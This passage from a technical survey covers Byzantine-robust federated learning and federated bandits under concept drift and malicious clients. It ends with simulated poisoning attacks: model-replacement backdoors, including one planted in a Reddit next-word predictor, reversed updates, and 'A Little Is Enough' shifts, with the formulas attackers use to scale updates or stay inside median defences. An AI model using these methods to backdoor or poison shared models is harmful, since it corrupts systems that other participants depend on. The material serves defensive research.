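$$\delta < \frac{1}{60c\,\big(B^2 + \alpha(1-p)\big)}$$

Here $c$ is the constant of the robust rule and $B$ describes how far clients' gradients diverge as the overall gradient grows. In an example from Otsuka and colleagues, $c = 10$, $B = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. With $p = 0.1$, DeMoA then tolerates fewer than one malicious client in 540. Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because it doesn't tighten further as $p$ approaches zero. The tolerated share rises for smaller $\alpha$, reaching 18.5% at $\alpha = 0.01$, but $B^2 = 0.1$ alone would bring it below 2%.

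In Otsuka and colleagues' experiments, five of the 25 clients (20%) were malicious. With $p = 0.1$, about one round in 13 has more malicious than honest participants. On CIFAR-10, federated averaging with centred clipping collapsed in the first epoch, both with and without ordinary momentum. DeMoA with the same rule trained stably and had the highest final accuracy in most settings, but it did poorly with some other robust rules. They did not test attacks designed to exploit the stored averages.

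DeMoA sends no extra messages, but the server has to recognise every client and store a model-sized vector for each. The analysed version also starts with a round in which every client takes part. These requirements are feasible for a group of hospitals, but FedRo's larger samples are more realistic for a million phones that may never return.

### Honest data that drift

All these guarantees treat the honest clients' data as fixed. When data drift, clients rarely change at the same time. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a keyboard during a breaking news story, when people in different places start typing a new phrase at different times. The paper calls the relationship between inputs and labels a concept, and the drift is staggered if clients move between concepts at different times.

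During the transition, no single model suits every client. Suppose each client has squared loss $(x-a)^2/2$, where $a$ is 0 for the old concept and 1 for the new one, and a share $q$ of clients has moved. The average loss is lowest at $x = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)/2$. This minimum is zero before and after the transition and 0.125 halfway through. A median instead keeps the model at 0 until half the clients have moved, then switches it to 1. When 40% have moved, the average loss is 0.2 with the median and 0.12 with the best single value. The clients with new data bear all of the median's loss, and the median cannot distinguish them from attackers.

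Jothimurugesan and colleagues train several models, one per concept. In their method, FedDrift, each client tests all current models on its newest data. If the lowest loss has risen by more than a threshold $\theta$ since the previous time step, the client starts a new model of its own. Otherwise it joins the group whose model has the lowest loss. The server then looks for groups that have learned the same concept. Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of model $i$ on the data of group $j$. The distance between two groups is

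$$\max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\ L_{ji} - L_{jj},\ 0)$$

and the server keeps merging the closest two until no pair is less than $\theta$ apart. It repeats this at every time step, because two young models of the same concept may need more training before they become similar.

On a version of MNIST with four concepts that appeared at different times among ten clients, FedDrift averaged 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for a method given the true concepts and 83.0% for federated averaging. On satellite images from five world regions over 16 years, FedDrift reached 64.8% and federated averaging 58.6%. But on one synthetic dataset, a single model trained only on recent data did slightly better than FedDrift. The synthetic results leave out the time steps at which drift occurs, when no method could have adapted yet.

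FedDrift requires clients that take part in every round. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, avoid this by linking models to data instead of clients. In their method, FEROMA, each client sends a short statistical profile of its current data, with added noise for privacy. The server compares this profile $d_{i,t}$ with the profiles from the previous round and builds the client's next starting model as a weighted average of the previous round's models, with weights

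$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\big(-\lVert d_{i,t} - d_{j,t-1} \rVert\big)$$

It can also drop weights below a cutoff. If a clinic buys a new scanner, the clinic's next model comes mainly from clinics that already had that scanner, and its own history has little effect on the model.

Li and colleagues tested data that changed every one, two or four rounds. Averaged over these rates and several kinds of heterogeneity, FEROMA reached 90.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 76.6% for the best alternative, 71.8% for federated averaging and 57.0% for FedDrift. FedDrift performed well in its original paper, where each concept lasted longer. When data change every few rounds, a new model probably has too little time to train. On two datasets that Li and colleagues left unmodified, chest X-rays and pictures of household objects, FEROMA and FedDrift were within half a percentage point of each other.

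In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) model drift as a Markov chain, in which the next data distribution depends only on the current one. They bound the error on future data for periodic, gradual and random drift.

FedDrift and FEROMA rely on what clients report to adapt, which an attacker can exploit. In FedDrift, grouping clients can concentrate attackers. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and 12 honest clients have moved to a new concept, the ten can join that group and make up about 45% of it. In FEROMA, an attacker could gain weight in an honest client's next model by sending a copy of that client's profile. Jothimurugesan and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" to describe honest clients with different concepts that end up sharing one model. The main experiments of Li and colleagues include no malicious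 clients.

### Drift and attackers together

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, prove guarantees for changing losses and Byzantine clients at the same time. In their setting, the server chooses a model $w_t$ in each round before the honest clients' average loss $f_t$ is known, and $f_t$ can change in any way from round to round. They measure performance by regret:

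$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) - \min_w \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w)$$

This is the total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Without attackers, and with strongly convex losses, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$, so the average excess loss per round goes to zero. With attackers and a robust rule, the bound of Dong and colleagues has an extra term

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\,C_\delta^2\,\sigma^2\,T$$

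where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature, $C_\delta$ depends on the rule and the malicious fraction, and $\sigma$ now limits how far any honest client's gradient can be from the honest average. The bound on the excess loss per round no longer goes to zero, however long training lasts.

They show with three clients that this term is unavoidable. Two are honest, with losses $(w-\sigma)^2/2$ and $(w+\sigma)^2/2$, so the best model is $w = 0$. Training starts at $w = \sigma$, which is ideal for the first honest client, so that client keeps sending $\sigma$. The attacker also sends $\sigma$, so two of the three values are identical, the geometric median returns $\sigma$, and the model never moves. The excess loss is $\sigma^2/2$ in every round.

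The losses in this example never change, so the permanent error comes from disagreement between honest clients, not from drift. Heterogeneity causes the same error floor when data are fixed. Dong and colleagues also prove that momentum reduces regret back to order $\sqrt{T}$ or $\log T$, but only if all honest losses are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, which rules out drift.

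A model can also have low regret without keeping up with its data. If the best value of $w$ is 0 for the first half of training and 1 for the second, the best fixed model is 0.5. A server that used 0.5 throughout would have zero regret but would never use the best value for the current round. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that compares each $w_t$ with the best model for that round. Dong and colleagues cite one bound on dynamic regret with Byzantine participants, for networks without a central server. That bound allows only a small number of Byzantine participants, while Dong and colleagues' own result allows almost half.

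The evidence for a practical system that handles both problems is experimental. In *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), clients test each other's updates on their private data, using a cryptographic protocol that keeps the data and updates secret. If up to $f$ clients are malicious, each update goes to $2f+1$ randomly chosen clients, so most of them are honest. The update's score is a trimmed mean of the changes in accuracy on their data, and the server keeps the updates with the highest scores.

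Clients can replace their test data as conditions change. In simulations, Choi and colleagues found that SLVR adapted to shifts that caused large losses of accuracy in earlier defences, such as a move from MNIST to photographs of house numbers. Drift would be harder to handle if it reached clients at different times. While only a tenth of clients have the new data, most of the clients judging updates still have the old data and may give a low score to an honest update that helps with the new data.

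## Theory of phased estimation: Byzantine clients in federated bandits

In gradient training, clients compute updates from data they already hold. In a federated bandit problem, clients collect data as they go, and the server decides what they sample next. A false report can therefore distort the current estimate and keep the server from getting the data that would correct it.

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among $K$ options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Arm $k$ pays a random reward with an unknown average $\mu_k$, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Regret here is the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm $k^*$:

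$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu_{k^*} - \mu_{k_t})$$

where $k_t$ is the choice in round $t$. If the best arm pays 0.9 on average and another pays 0.8, each choice of the second arm adds 0.1. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner has to try poor arms to find out that they are poor, and even the best methods have regret that grows at least as fast as $\log T$.

*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) gives two examples of a federated bandit problem. In the first, a base station looks for the radio channel that is free most often across its area, but only the devices spread over that area can measure this. In the second, a recommendation service looks for the items that are most popular overall without seeing what each user likes.

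### How one report removes the best arm

Fed2-UCB, which Shi and Shen proposed in 2021, works in phases. Each client samples every remaining arm a set number of times and reports its average reward for each. The server averages these reports across clients, drops the arms that look clearly worse than the best one, and sends back the list of those that remain. This continues until one arm is left. Clients keep their individual rewards private and communicate only once per phase.

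Demirel and colleagues point out that a single Byzantine client can defeat this method by reporting honestly on every arm except the best one, for which it reports minus infinity. The overall average for that arm is then also minus infinity, so the server drops the arm.

A server that knows rewards lie between 0 and 1 can reject reports outside that range, but a Byzantine client can still mislead it with values inside the range. Suppose nine of ten clients honestly report 0.9 for the best arm and 0.8 for the second, while the tenth reports 0 for the best arm and 1 for the second. The averages become 0.81 and 0.82, and the server will drop the better arm once it has enough data to detect a difference of 0.01.

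After that, no client samples the best arm again. Each client loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over the next 10,000 rounds, even if the attacker is honest from then on. In gradient training, the gradients that honest clients compute at a corrupted model usually point back towards a better one. Here, honest clients can't correct the error because they report only on the remaining arms. An attacker has to succeed in only one phase, so the server needs a guarantee that holds in all of them.

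### Fed-MoM-UCB

Demirel and colleagues replace the average with a median of means in a method called Fed-MoM-UCB. They assume that client $i$ receives the reward

$$X_{i,k}(t) = \mu_k + \xi_{i,k} + \zeta_t$$

when it samples arm $k$. The term $\xi_{i,k}$ is a fixed difference between this client and the population, with spread $\sigma_c$, and $\zeta_t$ is fresh noise with spread $\sigma$. The server knows both spreads and an upper limit on the malicious fraction $\delta$, which must be below one half. It recruits all $n$ clients at the start.

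By the end of phase $p$, each client has sampled every surviving arm $s(p)$ times in total and reports its averages $\hat\mu_{i,k}(p)$. As in bucketing, the server randomly divides the clients into groups. There are $G = \lceil \alpha n \rceil$ groups of about $B$ clients each, where $\alpha$ is the group ratio. For each arm, it averages the reports within every group and takes the median of the group averages:

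$$U_k^g(p) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{group } g} \hat\mu_{i,k}(p), \qquad \bar U_k(p) = \mathrm{median}\big(U_k^1(p), \dots, U_k^G(p)\big)$$

With ten clients in five groups of two, two attackers can spoil at most two groups. If they land in different groups and both send minus infinity, the median is the lowest of the three honest group averages, which is a little too low but still a reasonable estimate.

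The server drops arm $k$ if

$$\bar U_k(p) + E_p \le \max_j \bar U_j(p) - E_p$$

The confidence width $E_p$ is a limit on how far an estimate can be from the true average $\mu_k$, except with small probability. An arm therefore leaves only if its highest plausible value is no higher than the lowest plausible value of the leader. As long as every estimate is within $E_p$ of the truth, this can't happen to the best arm. Demirel and colleagues set

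$$E_p = 2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s(p)}} + \sigma_c\right)\sqrt{\frac{4\eta-1}{2\eta-1}\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{B}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha-\delta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest share of groups that contain only honest clients. All the estimates are within their widths in every phase, with probability at least $1-\nu$, if the number of clients is about

$$n = \frac{4\ln(KT/\nu)}{(4\eta-1)\,\alpha \ln 2}$$

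The factor $KT$ appears because the guarantee must hold for every arm in each of up to $T$ phases. For ten arms, 50,000 rounds, $\nu = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the server needs 145 clients.

### The margin that remains

More phases shrink only the first part of $E_p$. A client that samples an arm a million times learns its own average very precisely, but that average still differs from the population's by $\xi_{i,k}$. Averaging over more clients would normally reduce this difference, which is why Fed2-UCB keeps recruiting. Fed-MoM-UCB can't reduce it this way because its groups don't grow. If the server makes $\alpha n$ groups, each has about $1/\alpha$ clients, whatever $n$ is. The ratio $\alpha$ must exceed $2\delta$, or attackers spread across the groups could corrupt half of them. With $\delta = 0.1$, a group therefore has fewer than five clients.

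This leaves an error margin of

$$\omega = 8\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{4\eta-1}{2\eta-1}\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{B}}$$

The method guarantees to remove an arm only if its gap $\Delta_k = \mu_{k^*} - \mu_k$ is larger than $\omega$. For $\delta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and groups of two, $\eta$ is 0.75 and the fraction under the root is $2/0.5 = 4$. The margin is then

$$\omega = 8\sigma_c\sqrt{4 \times 0.693/2} \approx 9.4\,\sigma_c$$

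Demirel and colleagues used $\sigma_c = 0.01$ in their experiments, which would give a margin of 0.094. If clients differed more, with $\sigma_c = 0.1$, which seems more realistic for people's tastes, the margin would be 0.94. On a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee would cover almost no arms.

Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.25 allows groups of four but leaves fewer groups to outnumber the spoiled ones, so the margin falls only to $8.8\,\sigma_c$. As $\alpha$ approaches $2\delta$, the margin goes to infinity.

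Much of the margin's size comes from the proof, although Demirel and colleagues call the margin unavoidable for this estimator. Suppose client differences follow a normal distribution, there are many groups, and there is no sampling noise. Attackers who corrupt a quarter of the groups can move the median to the 67th percentile of the honest group averages, which is only about $0.3\,\sigma_c$ too high. By raising one arm and lowering another, they can reverse a gap of about $0.6\,\sigma_c$. The guaranteed margin is 15 times that gap. Some margin would remain under any rule, because heterogeneity makes some error unavoidable here, as it does in gradient training.

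### Regret and experiments

The regret bound for Fed-MoM-UCB counts only arms whose gap exceeds $\beta = \omega + \epsilon$, where the operator chooses $\epsilon > 0$. Leaving out constants, rounding and communication, the total over all clients is of order

$$\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k > \beta} \frac{1}{\Delta_k - \omega}\,\ln\frac{KT}{\nu}$$

The logarithm comes entirely from the number of clients, since the number of samples each client needs does not depend on $T$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\sigma_c = 0.01$ and the settings above, the server drops an arm with a gap of 0.4 after each client has sampled it about 240 times, and an arm with a gap of 0.2 after about 2,000 samples per client.

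The regret definition used here ignores the loss from playing arms inside the margin. In one experiment, the arms left at the end had mean rewards of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Fed-MoM-UCB then has clients play these arms equally often, which loses an average of 0.083 per round compared with playing only the best arm. Under the usual definition, which counts this loss, regret would keep growing in proportion to $T$.

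The operator can also choose how often clients report. A single phase is enough to remove every arm outside the margin, but clients must then keep sampling very poor arms until they have enough data to rule out the mediocre ones. Using more phases removes the worst arms sooner but requires more communication.

Demirel and colleagues tested the method on ten arms with average rewards from 0.4 to 0.95. They counted the top three as good and the other seven, with averages up to 0.75, as bad. In the strong attack, malicious clients recorded rewards between 0 and 0.1 for good arms and between 0.9 and 1 for bad ones. In the mild attack, they falsified only the rewards for good arms.

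| Attack | Malicious clients | Reported average, best arm | Reported average, best of the bad arms | Result for Fed2-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 0.77 | 0.79 | settled on a bad arm |
| Mild | 20% | 0.77 | 0.75 | kept a good arm |
| Mild | 25% | 0.73 | 0.75 | settled on a bad arm |

Fed2-UCB failed exactly when the averages ranked the arms in the wrong order. Under the mild attack, the order changes when 22% of clients are malicious, so a small increase in attackers near that threshold turned success into permanent loss. Recruiting more clients didn't help, since a fifth of the new ones were malicious too. Under the strong attack, one version of Fed2-UCB recruited an average of 16,710 clients and still chose a bad arm.

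Fed-MoM-UCB removed all seven bad arms in all three cases, with between 89 and 96 clients. It had higher regret than Fed2-UCB under the mild attack at 20%, partly because its wide confidence intervals kept clients reporting for longer. The groups in these tests contained one client each, so the server took a plain median. Demirel and colleagues used larger groups only in a third test, which had 10% malicious clients and compared group ratios, but did not include Fed2-UCB. In that test, a version with 123 clients in groups of two had lower regret than one with 362 clients in groups of four. None of the attacks was designed to stay within the differences between honest clients, where the method is weakest in theory.

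### When all clients face the same rewards

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) avoids the permanent margin by assuming that honest clients don't differ. It studies linear bandits, in which each arm is a known vector $a$ of $d$ features and its average reward is $\langle \theta^*, a \rangle$, the inner product with an unknown vector $\theta^*$. Trying one arm therefore gives information about similar ones. Every client has the same $\theta^*$, and the set of malicious clients is fixed.

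Their algorithm, RCLB, also eliminates arms in phases. The server decides how often to sample each arm and divides the work among the clients. Each client estimates $\theta^*$ by least squares and sends its estimate $\hat\theta_i$. The server could first combine these vectors robustly, but this can add a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret. Instead, it computes what each client's estimate implies for each arm and takes the median of those numbers:

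$$\hat\mu_a = \mathrm{median}_i\,\langle \hat\theta_i, a \rangle$$

In phase $\ell$, the server drops an arm if its median is more than $2\gamma_\ell$ below the highest, with

$$\gamma_\ell = C\,(1 + \delta\sqrt{n})\,2^{-\ell}$$

and $C$ a constant. The clients together take enough samples to estimate an arm's reward to within about $2^{-\ell}$. Each client takes only a share $1/n$ of them, so its own estimate has an error of about $\sqrt n\,2^{-\ell}$. Attackers can hide in that error and shift the median by about a fraction $\delta$ of it, which gives the second term in $\gamma_\ell$. Both terms halve with every phase. In Fed-MoM-UCB, the corresponding shift stops shrinking once the differences between clients dominate.

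Ignoring constants and logarithms, each honest client's regret is at most

$$\left(\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{dT}$$

A client that works alone has regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, collaboration multiplies this by a factor of 0.2, which cuts regret by about four fifths despite the attackers. With 10,000 clients and the same share malicious, the factor is 0.11, and adding more clients never brings it below 0.1.

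Mitra and colleagues prove that a loss of order $\delta\sqrt T$ is unavoidable, however many clients there are. The proof covers methods that give every client the same arm in each round, as theirs do, and assumes that each client is malicious with probability $\delta$. Like the earlier lower bounds, it uses two cases that look the same to the server. A different arm is best in each case, by about $\delta/\sqrt T$. Attackers can hide a gap this small because a client can estimate an arm's average only to within about $1/\sqrt T$, even after $T$ samples. The server therefore loses about $\delta/\sqrt T$ per round in at least one case, or $\delta\sqrt T$ in total. The loss per round goes to zero as $T$ grows, unlike the loss from arms inside a fixed margin. The proof does not establish whether the factor $\sqrt d$ in the upper bound is also necessary.

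In Mitra and colleagues' simulations with 50 arms, five features and 10% malicious clients, regret grew in proportion to $T$ when the server used averages, but more slowly with RCLB. Regret also fell as the number of clients increased from 20 to 80. Their first attack added or subtracted 5 from rewards whose averages were at most 1, which a median can easily resist. They leave the case of clients with similar but not identical rewards to future work.

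### Clients that are malicious only some of the time

Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, let the set of malicious clients change over time and don't eliminate arms. In their algorithm, Byzantine-UCB, each client sees its own set of options in every round and picks the one with the highest plausible reward. From time to time, it sends the server two summaries:

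$$\sum_t x_t x_t^\top \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t x_t r_t$$

where $x_t$ is the feature vector of the option it chose and $r_t$ is the reward. The first records which directions the client has explored and the second what it found there. The server adds each summary to a running total for that client, takes the geometric median of the totals across clients, and calculates an estimate of $\theta^*$. Since every option stays available, later honest data can correct a bad estimate.

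The malicious clients can change over time, but the same majority of clients must be honest in every round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious at a time and the attackers move to ten new clients after each report, the guarantee no longer applies with the fifth group, because only 50 clients have always been honest. The restriction comes from the running totals, which permanently keep a client's false reports even after it becomes honest. Worker momentum also retains false reports, but their influence fades over time.

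| | Fed-MoM-UCB | RCLB | Byzantine-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | fixed set, under half | fixed set, under half | set may change, under half ever malicious |
| Honest clients' rewards | differ around a common average | same $\theta^*$, same arms | same $\theta^*$, options vary by client and round |
| Permanent elimination | yes | yes | no |
| Regret per honest client | bounded only for arms outside the margin | $(\delta + 1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{dT}$ | $d\,T^{3/4}$ |
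| Reports to the server | one or more, not growing with $T$ | about $\log(nT)$ | about $\sqrt T$ |

The bound for Byzantine-UCB is much weaker. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 while $\sqrt T$ is 100, and adding clients doesn't reduce each client's share of the bound. Jadbabaie and colleagues don't know whether $T^{3/4}$ is the best possible. The rate is slow partly because the algorithm doesn't use the malicious fraction $\delta$, so it takes the same precautions even when there are no attackers. With a small upper bound on $\delta$, the server can form three times as many groups as there are malicious clients and take the geometric median of the group averages. The dependence on $T$ then becomes $\delta^{1/4}T^{3/4} + \sqrt T$. The first term shrinks slowly as $\delta$ falls, and even $\delta = 0.01$ reduces it only by a factor of about three.

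Some bandit papers use "adversarial" or "Byzantine" for weaker threats. Jadbabaie and colleagues note that *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (2022) assumes corrupted data follow a fixed but unknown distribution. *Federated Linear Bandits with Finite Adversarial Actions* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses "adversarial" for options that change over time. An extension of its method handles false rewards but adds a term to the regret bound that is proportional to the total corruption. If a fifth of the clients report false rewards in every round, that total grows with $T$ and the bound becomes useless.

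### Giving dropped arms another chance

*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents DeMABAR, an algorithm that keeps sampling every arm but samples the arms that look worse less often. Clients exchange reports with their neighbours in a network instead of using a server. The number of samples an arm gets in each phase is roughly proportional to $1/\hat\Delta_k^2$, where $\hat\Delta_k$ is its gap from the best arm, as estimated in the previous phase. An arm that seems 0.4 worse than the best gets a quarter as many samples as one that seems 0.2 worse. Each phase relies on fresh estimates, so an arm that looked bad because of false reports can recover.

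If attackers introduce a total corruption $C_m$ in phase $m$, the extra samples of bad arms in a later phase $s$ are at most of order $C_m 2^{-(s-m)}$. The effect halves with each phase and is below 1% after seven. This protection matters most when attackers briefly outnumber what the aggregation rule can handle. Against Byzantine clients who lie in every phase, DeMABAR relies on a trimmed mean of the neighbours' reports, and at most a known fraction $\delta < 1/2$ of any client's neighbours may be malicious. Ignoring logarithms, a client's regret is then of order

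$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0} \frac{1}{v_i\,\Delta_k} + \frac{K}{v_{\min}\,\Delta}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the smallest neighbourhood size among client $i$ and its neighbours, $v_{\min}$ is the smallest in the whole network, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap above zero. Larger neighbourhoods therefore reduce regret. An earlier method, from *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), beats working alone if each client has at least $3f+1$ neighbours, with $f$ the limit on Byzantine clients, but Hu and colleagues note that it gains only a constant factor. In their own test with two Byzantine clients, DeMABAR did about as well as a good algorithm that clients ran alone. They attribute this to the small network.

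Both methods assume that reward distributions never change. If they do, elimination can fail even without attackers, because an arm rightly dropped in the first phase may later become the best. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2023) presents a method that detects sudden changes and restarts learning. This suits clients that all face the same change. When clients differ, a restart may be unnecessary, because an arm's rewards can rise for one client and fall for another, leaving the best arm overall unchanged.

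*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) proposes DRFC, which ignores such local changes. At regular intervals, all clients sample every arm again, including those they had stopped using. They switch arms only if the new data show that a different arm has the highest average across clients. In a simulation with 249 local changes and no change in the best overall arm, DRFC had a regret of 180, compared with 18,016 and 18,992 for two methods that restart after local changes.

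Frequent scans waste rounds on poor arms, while infrequent ones leave clients on an outdated arm for longer. Memory length involves a similar tradeoff. Peng shows that if rewards rise and fall in a cycle, a method that remembers less than half a cycle and adapts quickly to real changes will also switch when the best arm is only temporarily behind. On MovieLens film ratings, a version of DRFC with a longer window made no false switches, while three faster detectors had false-switch rates of 90% or more.

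DRFC has no protection against Byzantine clients, because it gives every client equal weight in a plain average. Replacing the average with a median could make even honest clients switch to a worse arm. Suppose five honest clients each get 0.1 more reward from arm A than from arm B. Then one client's advantage for A rises to 0.9, while the other four start getting 0.1 more from B. The average advantage of A is still 0.1, so A is still the best arm overall, but the median is now −0.1 and the clients would switch to B. No published method appears to guarantee low regret when honest rewards drift and some clients are Byzantine.

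Reinforcement learning extends bandits to problems in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) studied a federated version in which malicious clients reported a value of −1,000,000 for every action in every situation. Errors grew by several orders of magnitude under plain averaging, but with robust aggregation, collaboration still reduced the error of the worst-performing client.

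## Simulated attacks within a round: oversized updates and updates that blend in

A convergence theorem bounds the worst-case error, but a model can stay within the bound and still be useless. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that such results ignore constants, so an error of $100/\sqrt{m}$ counts the same as one of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Researchers therefore simulate attacks to measure how much damage they do.

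Researchers usually run the server and all the clients on one machine, make a fraction δ of the clients malicious, and choose an aggregation rule. They train the model once with the attack and once without, and measure the difference in accuracy on test data. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes, so an attack that reduces accuracy to about 10% has left the model no better than guessing. Fang and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and repeated each test 50 times. They also told the server how many clients were malicious, which favours the defence.

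### Random noise and reversed updates

The simplest attack is to send random numbers. Fang and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the clients' honest values for each parameter and had the malicious clients draw from it. On MNIST, this barely changed the error rate under Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. This noise has the same average and spread as honest updates, so it resembles the sampling noise that training already tolerates. Much larger noise ruins a plain average, but robust rules discard it or limit its effect.

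Reversing the honest update does more harm because all the malicious clients then pull the same way. Suppose honest clients send $\bar x$ and malicious clients send $-\varepsilon\bar x$. The plain average is

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar x - \delta\varepsilon\,\bar x = (1-\delta-\delta\varepsilon)\,\bar x$$

If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is malicious and each sends the average honest update multiplied by $-\varepsilon$, plain averaging gives $(1-\delta)-\delta\varepsilon$ times the average honest update. This factor becomes negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, made nine of 25 clients malicious and set $\varepsilon = 10$. By this formula, each round moves the model about three times as far as the average honest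 update would, in the opposite direction. In their CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under plain averaging fell to 10%.

### Replacing the whole model

An attacker can also use an oversized update to install a model of its own. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, derived the update that this takes. Their server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_s}{n} \sum_{i \in S_t} u_{i,t}$$

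where $\eta_s$ is a learning rate that the server applies to the updates. The attacker trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well but contains a backdoor. For the new shared model to equal $X$, the malicious client $a$ must send

$$u_{a,t} = \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X - w_t) - \sum_{i \in S_t,\; i \neq a} u_{i,t} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X - w_t)$$

This is the calculation by which one client can set a mean to any value, except that the attacker ignores what the others send, which it can do late in training because honest updates then largely cancel. The scaling factor is therefore $n/\eta_s$, which equals $k$ if the server simply averages the updates of $k$ selected clients, since $\eta_s$ is then $n/k$.

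The CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, ten per round, and $\eta_s = 1$, which gives a factor of 100. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.53 in the attacker's. The attacker sends 100 × 0.03 = 3. If the other nine clients' updates add up to 0.02, the new value is 0.50 + 3.02/100 = 0.5302.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. After a single malicious update, it did so almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on the normal task did not change. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued. Training on poisoned data without scaling up the update failed to create the backdoor in one round.

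They also trained a next-word predictor on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted the model to predict a chosen word after the beginning of a chosen sentence. With eight malicious clients, it did so half the time, averaged over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more malicious clients for a similar effect, but the paper gives two different figures, 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) in its results section.

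Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a related attack a few months later, in which the malicious client trains on backdoor examples with a higher learning rate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, defending their own method, wrote that this attack changed the label of only one image, did not work on large networks, and required the attacker to take part in every round because the model otherwise lost the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still calls model replacement highly effective, but less realistic because it assumes a stronger attacker.

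### What clipping changes

A server can remove most of this power by limiting the length of updates. If the limit equals the length of $X - w_t$, the attacker can't scale up its update, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment it would move the model only 1% of the way to $X$. A limit five times as long would let it move the model 5% of the way. The attacker then needs more clients or more rounds, and honest training counteracts its updates in the meantime.

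Clipping does not rule out backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller scaling factors, which replace the model only partly, could still give good backdoor accuracy. In their tests, client-level differential privacy, which bounds each client's influence on the model, made the attack less effective but also reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task.

Limiting the length of updates also weakens reversed updates. If no update can be longer than $\bar x$, then $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 and the average is at least $(1-2\delta)\,\bar x$. With 20% malicious clients, the model moves in the right direction at no less than 60% of its normal speed.

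Krum creates a different opportunity. It copies one update in full, so a malicious update needs no scaling if Krum selects it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective. They also showed how to train a backdoored model that looks normal, by minimising

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ covers both the normal task and the backdoor, and $\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$ measures whatever the server would regard as suspicious.

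Against a robust server, then, a modest update that the server accepts does more damage than a huge one that it rejects. Two well-known attacks of this kind, "A little is enough" and inner-product manipulation, share a common form, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out:

$$x_{\text{mal}} = \bar x + z\,a$$

Every malicious client starts from an estimate $\bar x$ of the honest average and adds a shift of size $z$ in direction $a$. The attacks differ in how they choose the direction and how they keep the shift plausible.

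### A small shift in every parameter

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, shift each parameter by $z$ standard deviations of the honest values. They want the largest shift that a median or trimmed mean will accept. With $f$ malicious clients, the attackers need $s$ honest clients to make up a majority, and they choose $z$ so that about that many honest values should lie even farther out:

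$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f, \qquad \Phi(z) = \frac{n-s}{n}$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, $s$ is 2 and $\Phi(z)$ is 0.96, so $z$ is 1.75.

Suppose the honest values for one parameter have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. All 24 malicious clients send −0.10 + 1.75 × 0.20 = 0.25. If two of the 26 honest clients send values above 0.25 and the other 24 send values below it, the median of all 50 values is exactly 0.25. The server then raises a parameter that it should have lowered, even though the median is within the range of honest values.

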